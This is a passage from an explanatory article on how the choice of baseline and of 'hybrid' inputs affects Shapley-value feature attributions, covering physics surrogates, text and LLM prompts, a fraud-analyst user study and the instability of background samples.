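The features can also be small regions of a physical field, such as the temperature throughout a room. A neural operator is a network used in place of a physics simulation to predict one field from another, such as the temperature a minute from now from the current temperature. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to estimate, in a single run, the Shapley value of each input region for the prediction at one chosen point.

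They mostly use a baseline of zero. In a model of heat, a region set to zero adds no heat. But in Darcy flow, the slow movement of a fluid through porous ground, the input is permeability, or how easily the fluid passes through each region, so a region set to zero blocks the fluid completely. The network's training data contained no such regions, because Stiller and colleagues drew the permeabilities from a distribution that produces only positive values.

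For example, suppose fluid flows through two regions in a row with permeabilities a1 = 1 and a2 = 3, and the flow through both is 1/(1/a1 + 1/a2) = 0.75. With a baseline of zero, there is no flow unless both regions have their target values, so each scores 0.375. The scores would be equal whatever the two permeabilities were. With their mean, 2, as the baseline value for both regions, the baseline flow is 1. The less permeable region then scores about −0.39 and the other 0.14, so only the mean baseline shows which region slows the fluid down.

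In a two-dimensional field the fluid can flow around a blocked region, so the effect is less extreme but still large. Stiller and colleagues explained predictions for Darcy flow, and for a substance that spreads through a material and partly sticks to it, using first zero and then each field's own mean as the baseline. They used 30 test inputs and three points per input. At 1,024 regions, the median correlation between the two sets of reference scores was −0.24 for Darcy flow and −0.02 for the spreading substance. In one Darcy example they show, the zero baseline concentrated the scores in the regions around the chosen point, which control the flow into it, while the mean baseline spread the scores across the whole field.

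Their accuracy measure doesn't show which baseline is better, because it tests each explanation on hybrids made with that explanation's own baseline, as the deletion test on a linear model did. It checks how well the sum of the scores in a coalition predicts the model's output for the corresponding hybrid, with 1 as a perfect result. For Darcy flow with 64 regions, OperatorSHAP reached 0.90 with the zero baseline and 0.96 with the mean, and Stiller and colleagues conclude that the baseline made no meaningful difference to accuracy. These results show how accurately each explanation describes the comparison with its own baseline.

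They advise reporting the baseline with the scores. They also recommend a mean baseline for quantities that cannot be zero, such as permeability and density, and near boundaries where zero would contradict the physical conditions. For air flowing around a wing, for example, they average the velocity at each point across the training data, which gives a typical flow for that shape.

A plausible baseline can still produce implausible hybrids. Replacing an entire field with its mean preserves the total amount of a substance, but replacing only some regions generally doesn't. If the regions left unchanged have more than the average amount, the hybrid contains more of the substance than either the target or the baseline.

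## Sentences with words removed or replaced

Text has no natural zero to use as a baseline. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. Number 0 is one of the entries, so using it as the baseline would insert an unrelated token. The model then converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding can be set to all zeros, but the result doesn't correspond to any word and isn't guaranteed to have a neutral effect.

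Someone applying Baseline Shapley to text therefore has to decide what takes the place of an absent word. Take the sentence "The film was not bad", with "not" and "bad" as the features. (In the last row of the table, all five words are features.)

| What replaces absent words | Baseline | Hybrid that keeps "not" | Hybrid that keeps "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | The film was. | The film was not. | The film was bad. |
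| A mask token | The film was (mask) (mask). | The film was not (mask). | The film was (mask) bad. |
| Neutral words | The film was quite long. | The film was not long. | The film was quite bad. |
| An unrelated reference sentence | Two friends open a shop. | Two friends open not shop. | Two friends open a bad. |

Deleting "not", "bad" or both from "The film was not bad" produces one grammatical sentence, "The film was bad", and two fragments, "The film was not" and "The film was". The grammatical sentence reverses the original sentiment, which is acceptable because it shows the effect of "not". The fragments are a problem because the attributions depend on whatever output the model happens to give for them. Suppose a sentiment model gives the original sentence 0.5, "The film was bad" −0.8 and the baseline, "The film was", 0. If it gives "The film was not" 0, the attributions are 0.65 for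 "not" and −0.15 for "bad". If it gives that fragment −0.4, they are 0.45 and 0.05, so "bad" appears to make the review more positive.

A mask token marks where text is missing. *COFT* (2026), a paper on fairness in language models, uses masks because deleting a word alters the syntax and substituting another introduces a new attribute. The substituted sentence "The film was not long", for instance, makes a claim about length that the original does not. If a word consists of several tokens, the method replaces it with the same number of masks so that the other words keep their positions.

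Masks work best in models that learned to fill them in. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask as the baseline for Integrated Gradients because its model learned during training to treat a mask as missing information. Models that only predict the next token, as most chatbots do, have no such baseline, because they never learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token (used to bring texts to equal length) as a missing word.

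A whole reference sentence avoids artificial tokens, but its hybrids make sense only if it matches the target phrase by phrase.

### The word "strong" in a financial sentence

In *Shapley in Context* (July 2026), Chen and Guo apply Baseline Shapley to language models that read financial text. They build matching reference sentences by hand. One of the models is FinBERT, which estimates the probabilities that a text is positive, neutral or negative. Subtracting the negative probability from the positive one gives a sentiment score between −1 and 1.

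The target sentence, "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter", scores 0.94. The baseline, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scores −0.04. The opening words are the same in both, so their attribution is zero. Chen and Guo also explain a version of the target with "stable" instead of "strong", which scores 0.87.

| Target phrase | Baseline phrase | Attribution, "strong" version | Attribution, "stable" version |
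|---|---|---|---|
| strong or stable | (nothing) | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| earnings | financial statement | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| for this quarter | for this year | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | 0.98 | 0.91 |

"Strong" accounts for almost the whole difference. "Stable" gets less attribution and "earnings" gets more, which Chen and Guo explain by an interaction, because "stable" is vague when it is unclear what is stable. One hybrid used to compute these values begins "The company reported strong financial statement", which lacks an article, as the baseline does.

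No financial experts took part in these tests, although the paper's subtitle mentions domain expertise. Chen and Guo express financial expectations as axioms and compare the scores with their own knowledge of the companies. Under one axiom, the attribution of "strong" is not negative if putting the word in never lowers the output, whatever the other words are. Baseline Shapley has the same property for numbers. The axioms don't establish that a reference sentence is neutral.

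Another example compares sentences about stable earnings at Amazon and Coca-Cola. The attributions for "stable" and "earnings" are 0.38 and 0.36 for Amazon, and 0.52 and 0.61 for Coca-Cola. Chen and Guo conclude that "earnings" matters more for Coca-Cola. But the attributions sum to 0.74 for Amazon and 1.13 for Coca-Cola, while the target sentences score 0.61 and 0.91, so the baseline sentences must have scored about −0.13 and −0.22. The supposedly neutral wording was mildly negative for both companies, and more so for Coca-Cola. This gap between the baseline scores accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.39 difference between the two sums.

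Deletion can leave every hybrid grammatical if the features are optional words. Chen and Guo used a second model, BART-Large-MNLI, to assign a description of the lending company Upstart to an industry:

| Sentence | Probability of technology | Probability of finance |
|---|---|---|
| The company is a leading marketplace. | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| The company is a leading AI marketplace. | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| The company is a leading lending marketplace. | 0.05 | 0.82 |
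| The company is a leading AI lending marketplace. | 0.56 | 0.33 |

"AI" scores 0.55 for technology and −0.31 for finance, while "lending" scores −0.22 for technology and 0.48 for finance. All four sentences are correct English, but removing "lending" leaves an "AI marketplace", which sounds like a place to buy AI products. That hybrid describes a different business instead of withholding one fact about Upstart.

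The scores can still help diagnose a mistake. The same model gave an investment firm that uses machine learning a 64% probability of belonging to technology and 14% for finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" scored 0.50 for technology, while "quantitative investment management" scored 0.11 for finance. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave finance 65%, with a score of 0.36 for the investment phrase. Chen and Guo suggest that the first model needs further training on financial terms.

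### Five ways to remove a word

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, start from an objection to the existing concern about unfamiliar hybrids in text. If a trained model's confidence falls when a word is removed, the removal caused the fall, even if the new input is off-distribution. For them, the real problem is what determines the size of the fall.

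Hase and colleagues give the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain any prediction, the program replaces the word with a mask and runs the model again. The classification data contained no masks, so the model's output for the mask depends largely on its design, training settings and random starting weights. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and Hase and colleagues call an explanation that doesn't "socially misaligned".

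In 2021, they measured how well models cope with missing words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of that period, with ten random seeds each on two tasks. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and the other was to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, in five ways:

- telling the model to ignore the tokens, which leaves the others in their positions (an attention mask)
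- replacing them with mask tokens
- deleting them
- setting their embeddings to zero
- filling the gaps with likely words from another language model and combining the predictions

Each method removed the same tokens, so Hase and colleagues took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of more unfamiliar inputs. Attention masks and mask tokens reduced accuracy the least, and the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 percentage points. When BERT classified reviews, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens. When RoBERTa did, it was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with attention masks.

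Filling in likely words produces the most natural text, but it was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Accuracy may be a poor measure of familiarity here. If the program fills the gap in "The film was (mask)" with "great", the sentence is ordinary but contains new evidence for the wrong answer, much as an image generator can paint snow back around a husky.

### Training the model on incomplete texts

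Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete texts so that the hybrids resemble its training data. They add a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left. This improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the methods of removing words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

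The retrained model is a different model, though. Suppose the training data contain "The film was not bad", labelled positive, and "The film was really bad", labelled negative. Masking the fourth word turns both into "The film was (mask) bad", so the model learns to hedge. In general, it learns how likely each label is given the visible words. Baseline Shapley with masks then behaves much like conditional Shapley, because a word can get credit for what it suggests about the hidden ones. (Ren and colleagues' learned absence values, by contrast, leave the image classifier unchanged.)

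Explanations changed considerably after retraining. One test was to find the words whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the removals found by random search lowered confidence by an average of 56 points for ordinary models and 32 points for retrained ones. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easy to push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme. But a retrained model has also been trained to answer from a few words, so it may depend less on any one of them, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

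Hase and colleagues recommend retraining any model that someone intends to explain, and the retrained model can then make the actual predictions too. This suits a company that is still developing its system, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why an existing model made a past decision, because the retrained model might have made that decision for other reasons or made a different one.

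A cheaper correction leaves the original model as it is. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, add a small linear step after the model. If z is the list of scores that the model gives to the possible answers, the corrected scores are

R(z) = Wz + b

The program chooses W and b so that the corrected answer for an incomplete text matches the original answer for the complete one. They tested several models, including Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, which they gave medical exam questions with a made-up word in place of the missing ones. They measured how much removing features changed the overall frequency of each answer. They report that the correction often worked better than retraining across pictures, text and tables, and that deleting tokens or filling in average values gave inconsistent results.

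Matching the overall frequencies doesn't show that the model handles each hybrid sensibly. The linear step uses only the answer scores, so it treats two texts with the same scores alike, whichever words are missing. With this step, the explanation describes the corrected output instead of the model's own output. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each proportion of missing words. Adding a word to a coalition can then also change which correction applies, and the word's attribution includes the effect of that change.

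### Scores for the prompts of large language models

Users of commercial chatbots can't retrain them, so they usually represent an absent word by leaving it out of the prompt. *TokenSHAP* (2024) removes tokens and measures how similar the new answer is to the answer for the full prompt. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) does the same with larger units. In its experiment, GPT-4.1 mini predicts the most likely disease from a list of a patient's symptoms in the prompt. Each symptom is a feature, and the baseline is an empty string.

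Removing an item from a list leaves it grammatical but can change its meaning. If "fever" is missing, a reader may infer that the patient has no fever. Naudot and colleagues did not test other ways to represent absence, such as writing "temperature unknown". They measure similarity to the full answer, so a high score means that a symptom helps to reproduce that answer, which may be a wrong diagnosis.

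Naudot and colleagues focus mainly on randomness. Baseline Shapley scores are guaranteed to add up only if each hybrid always gives the same output, but a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. With two symptoms, if the prompt with only the first gets a similarity of 0.6 on one run and 0.7 on another, the sum of the scores can be off by 0.05. Storing and reusing one answer per coalition restores the sum, but Naudot and colleagues warn that this makes the model look more consistent than it is.

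Other studies represent absence differently. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model price information and sets an absent item, such as energy inflation, to its average value instead of deleting it. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling incomplete prompts by calculating its scores from a nearest-neighbour search over token embeddings. The scores therefore describe the nearest-neighbour model, which may not react to a missing token as the language model would. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) describes a case with and without a factor, such as an age of 79, and asks for both probabilities in one query. It argues that a model can compare two cases well even if its individual estimates are inexact.

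Chen and Guo put every coalition into one query. They asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risk factors section of companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, and treated the text under each heading as one feature. For Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, the average rating over 30 runs was 10. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 of those points (95% interval 3.92 to 4.15), market and liquidity risks for 2.75, and general risk factors for 0.22. The bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates and a run on its deposits, so Chen and Guo consider the result reasonable.

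GPT-5.2 never received a hybrid in this test. The prompt contained the full section, a request to rate each combination of headings, and an instruction to rate the empty combination and generic statements 0. The low score for general risk factors therefore partly reflects that instruction. The model may also have known about the collapse, which happened well before its release. Wells Fargo's 2024 report also got an average rating of 10, although that bank did not fail. The narrow intervals show that repeated runs agree, but not that the ratings describe how the model reads an incomplete report.

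For the shoe company Crocs, Chen and Guo used the 2020 text as the baseline for the 2021 text. When they asked for all the comparisons at once, GPT-5.2 first rated one year as riskier and then gave every coalition a score with the same sign. So they ran each comparison separately, which took about two minutes instead of ten seconds. The average increase in risk was 5.33 on a scale from −10 to 10. Financial and accounting risks contributed 2.80, and company and strategy risks contributed 1.84. Economic risks contributed −0.70, because the worst of the pandemic had passed.

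Here the hybrids combine whole sections from two different years. Most of their sentences are grammatical, but the sections can still contradict each other. Crocs had agreed to buy the shoe brand HEYDUDE, and the 2021 text covers the purchase under strategy and the resulting debt under finance. A hybrid with only the new finance section describes a company that has taken on heavy debt for a purchase its strategy section never mentions. Grouping the two headings would prevent this, but the purchase and the debt would no longer get separate scores.

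## Fraud analysts shown eight versions of the scores

Most of the tests described so far reran the model or compared the scores with a known formula. In April 2026, Inês Oliveira e Silva and colleagues at the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai tested explanations on people instead. Their study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, who saw Shapley scores for some cases and no explanation for others.

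The cases came from five datasets. Four are public and cover maternal health, German loan applicants, incomes and home equity credit. The fifth contains card payments from a real fraud-detection system. The researchers trained two models on each dataset, a logistic regression and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. They then explained the predictions with eight versions of the Shapley value:

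| Version | What absent features are replaced with |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero |
| Mean baseline | The mean of the feature |
| Uniform | A random value from the feature's range |
| Averaged-baseline | Values from randomly drawn cases, with each case's values kept together |
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature |
| Conditional | Values from cases similar to the target |
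| Counterfactual | Values from an input altered to reach a chosen output |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases whose outputs fall in a chosen range |

For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores, and short statements such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look up the case's feature values and how common those values were. They chose between "risk" and "no risk", then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing. They didn't know which version they were seeing, and the layout was always the same.

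Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, although the study calls all of them analysts. For every dataset, most participants said they had no specific knowledge of the field.

### One estimator design for eight versions

Programs for calculating Shapley scores use different approximations, so two versions of the scores can differ just because the programs make different errors. To prevent this, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the scores in a single step. They used the same design and training procedure for every version and changed only the rule for absent features.

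The training treats Shapley scores as the solution to a fitting problem. In the rent example from the first section, the baseline rent is 500 and the difference to explain is 1100. If area scores a, location must score 1100 − a. Adding each score to the baseline rent gives an estimate for the corresponding hybrid:

| Hybrid | Estimate from the scores | Actual output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's area, baseline's location | 500 + a | 800 | a − 300 |
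| Baseline's area, target's location | 1600 − a | 1000 | 600 − a |

The sum of the squared errors is smallest when a is 450, which is the Baseline Shapley score for area. With more features, the same method works if errors on very small and very large coalitions count more. During training, the network estimates scores for many cases and is adjusted to reduce their errors on four random coalitions per case. It still learns from the model's outputs on hybrids, so unreliable outputs there also affect its scores.

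Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked the networks against a slower calculation of each version. The network and the slower calculation agreed on the highest-scoring feature in 90% of cases for the zero baseline and 83% for the mean baseline, but only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one. The researchers conclude that approximation errors do not explain the differences between versions. This is less convincing for the counterfactual version, because almost half of its charts may have listed the wrong feature first.

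### Clearer explanations and more confident decisions

The study reports its results as odds ratios. Suppose participants rate an average explanation as clear 70% of the time, so the odds are 7 to 3. An odds ratio of 0.57 would lower that share to 57%, and an odds ratio of 1.52 would raise it to 78%. In the table, the odds ratios for clarity are relative to the average explained case, and those for confidence and accuracy are relative to cases without an explanation.

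| Version | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy | Deletion test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Mean baseline | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 | 0.19 |
| Uniform | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Averaged-baseline | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0.16 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Counterfactual | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
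| Filtered conditional | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

The odds that participants found an explanation clear were about twice as high with the mean baseline as with the zero baseline. The mean baseline did about as well as averaged-baseline Shapley, but only the joint-marginal version was reliably clearer than the average explanation. The median review took 16% longer with the zero baseline than without an explanation. With the mean baseline, it took 3% longer, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

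The mean baseline, conditional and counterfactual versions raised confidence the most. All eight estimates are above 1, but for the zero-baseline, uniform, averaged-baseline and joint-marginal versions, the standard errors are large enough that there may be no effect. The results are therefore less consistent than the abstract's phrase "consistently increased decision confidence" suggests.

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate improvement. For the mean baseline, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.55. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, that range would put them between 62% and 78% with one. The model's own errors mattered much more. Each one-unit increase in the study's measure of model error lowered the odds of a correct decision by about 80%.

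Oliveira e Silva and colleagues infer a risk of automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's advice, from the analysts' higher confidence and unchanged accuracy. More direct evidence would be that people accept wrong risk scores more often when they see an explanation.

### Why the zero baseline did best on the deletion test

The zero baseline had the best result on the deletion test and the worst rating for clarity. This deletion test tracks the model's uncertainty instead of its output. If H(k) is the uncertainty after the top k of d features have gone, the result is

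1 − (1/d) × Σ over k from 1 to d of [ H(k) − H(0) ] / [ H(d) − H(0) ]

A low number means that uncertainty rises quickly.

The study doesn't specify what value a removed feature takes. For the test, it cites *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021), which removed pixels from pictures by blurring them and found that the results depended heavily on the strength of the blur. A table of card payments can't be blurred, so the citation doesn't show how the 2026 study removed features. If it set them to zero, the test would favour the zero baseline, just as replacing pixels with black favours a black baseline.

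An invented model shows how the same ranking could do well on such a test and still confuse people. The model calculates the log-odds that an applicant will repay a loan as 0.05 × age + 0.2 × years in the current job.

| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Score with zero baseline | Score with mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 | 42 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Years in current job | 6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

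The zero baseline ranks age first. If the deletion test also sets removed features to zero, removing age first gives a result of 0.14 and removing the job first gives 0.31, so the zero baseline's order scores better. With averages as replacements, the opposite order scores better. But the chart for the zero baseline shows an age of 40 as the main reason, even though 40 is an ordinary age. Something similar may have confused the participants, who could see how common each value was, but the study didn't test this explanation.

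The filtered conditional version and the zero baseline scored best on the insertion test, another common measure, but participants found them the least clear. Across individual explanations, none of the usual quality measures was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the scores on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume they are easier to understand.

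### Whether hybrids made the difference

The study can't show whether hybrids caused any of these differences. Switching from a zero baseline to the mean changes the hybrids, but it also changes what the scores measure. The estimator's accuracy varies between versions as well.

The clarity ratings don't match how realistic the hybrids are. Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest, although its hybrids are even less realistic than those of averaged-baseline Shapley. Unrealistic hybrids could still be harmful, since people may find an explanation clear even when it misrepresents the model.

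A better test would keep the baseline fixed and change only the hybrids, for example by switching closely related features together. Separate results for logistic regression would also help, because hybrids cancel out of its scores on the log-odds scale. If the zero baseline confused people there too, hybrids could not be the reason. The published results combine both types of model, but the researchers have released the individual reviews, so others could try to separate them.

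Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to pictures or text, and that a controlled experiment can't show how people adapt to explanations over time. Their findings about fraud detection also draw on only five fraud analysts, who were no more accurate than the other participants but made the typical decision about 12% faster.

### Other evidence on confidence and accuracy

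Two earlier experiments, also with Feedzai researchers, used only professional fraud analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues asked three analysts to review card payments that the model was unsure about. The analysts were right 62% of the time when they saw only the payment data, 51% when they also saw the model's risk score, and 60% when they saw SHAP scores as well. The improvement from 51% to 60% was not statistically significant. The three conditions also came in a fixed order, so the analysts had more practice by the time they saw the SHAP scores.

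Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new payments. They made it more like the analysts' normal work:

- 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in reality, instead of half.
- The analysts could pass a difficult case to a senior colleague.
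- The measure of success was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, so an error on a large payment counted for more.

They also included random and irrelevant explanations for comparison, and used 500 payments per condition. They found no evidence that SHAP or the other two explanation methods helped. They say this reverses the result of the earlier study, which they describe as finding a significant gain in accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the risk score alone was not significant, so the two studies agree on that comparison.

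The evidence on confidence is mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people made a decision alone, then with an AI prediction, then with an explanation as well. The prediction improved their accuracy but left their confidence about the same. After they saw the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve further. Because the explanation always came last, some of the increase may come from spending more time on the case. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found that confidence rose after people saw feature scores or rules, but not after counterfactual explanations.

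Two other studies found no effect on confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale whether or not people saw an explanation. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations, but the explanations didn't significantly change their confidence or how often they accepted the advice. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They may have been reading the explanation instead of checking the advice, which is concerning even though their confidence stayed the same.

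These studies used different tasks and kinds of explanation, so they don't contradict the results for Shapley scores. But they suggest that showing people an explanation doesn't always raise their confidence.

### Redrawing the background sample

Averaged-baseline scores also change with the sample of cases used as baselines, a problem that a single fixed baseline avoids. This sample, called the background, often contains about 100 cases. Hwang, Lee and colleagues measured how much the scores change in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026). They kept the trained model fixed and explained each test case five times, drawing a new background of 100 cases each time. They compared all ten pairs of runs.

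These are the results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data whose explanations were among the least stable:

| Dataset | Test cases | Cases where the five runs disagreed on the top feature | Pairs of runs that disagreed on the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

Give Me Some Credit has ten features, few enough that the program could run all 1,024 coalitions, so the disagreement there probably comes from the backgrounds. German Credit has 16 features, so the program also had to sample coalitions, which adds variation.

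Small changes in scores can reorder features. Suppose two features have true average scores of 30 and 28, and their scores against individual baselines vary independently with a standard deviation of 40. Each feature's average over 100 baselines then has a standard error of 4, and two runs will rank the features differently about 46% of the time. With 1,600 baselines, the standard error falls to 1, and the rankings will differ about 14% of the time.

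The measured results show a similar pattern. On Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features differed in 49% of pairs with 100 background cases and in 19% with 1,600. But the scores changed so little that a standard measure of the distance between explanations barely showed the disagreement. On the diabetes data, the disagreement almost disappeared when the background was the whole training set of 313 people.

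The explanation for one German Credit applicant varied widely across five runs, although the model gave the applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk every time. The number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh, with scores from 0.004 to 0.084. No feature was among the top three in more than three runs. This is an extreme example; for a typical applicant in the same data, three features were each among the top three in at least four runs.

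Hwang and colleagues also tested a common way to stabilise the scores, which replaces the training data with a small number of representative cases. K-means clustering constructs these cases by averaging similar ones and rounding each feature to a value found in the data, so a constructed case may have a combination of values that no real applicant has. The scores hardly changed between runs, but they often differed from those calculated with the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when the cases were drawn at random.

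A fixed zero or mean baseline also gives repeatable scores, but that doesn't make it the right comparison either. In the analyst study, the six other versions each used a background of 100 cases. Participants never saw the scores change, because a trained network always gives the same scores for the same case, but training on a different background might have ranked other features highest in their charts.
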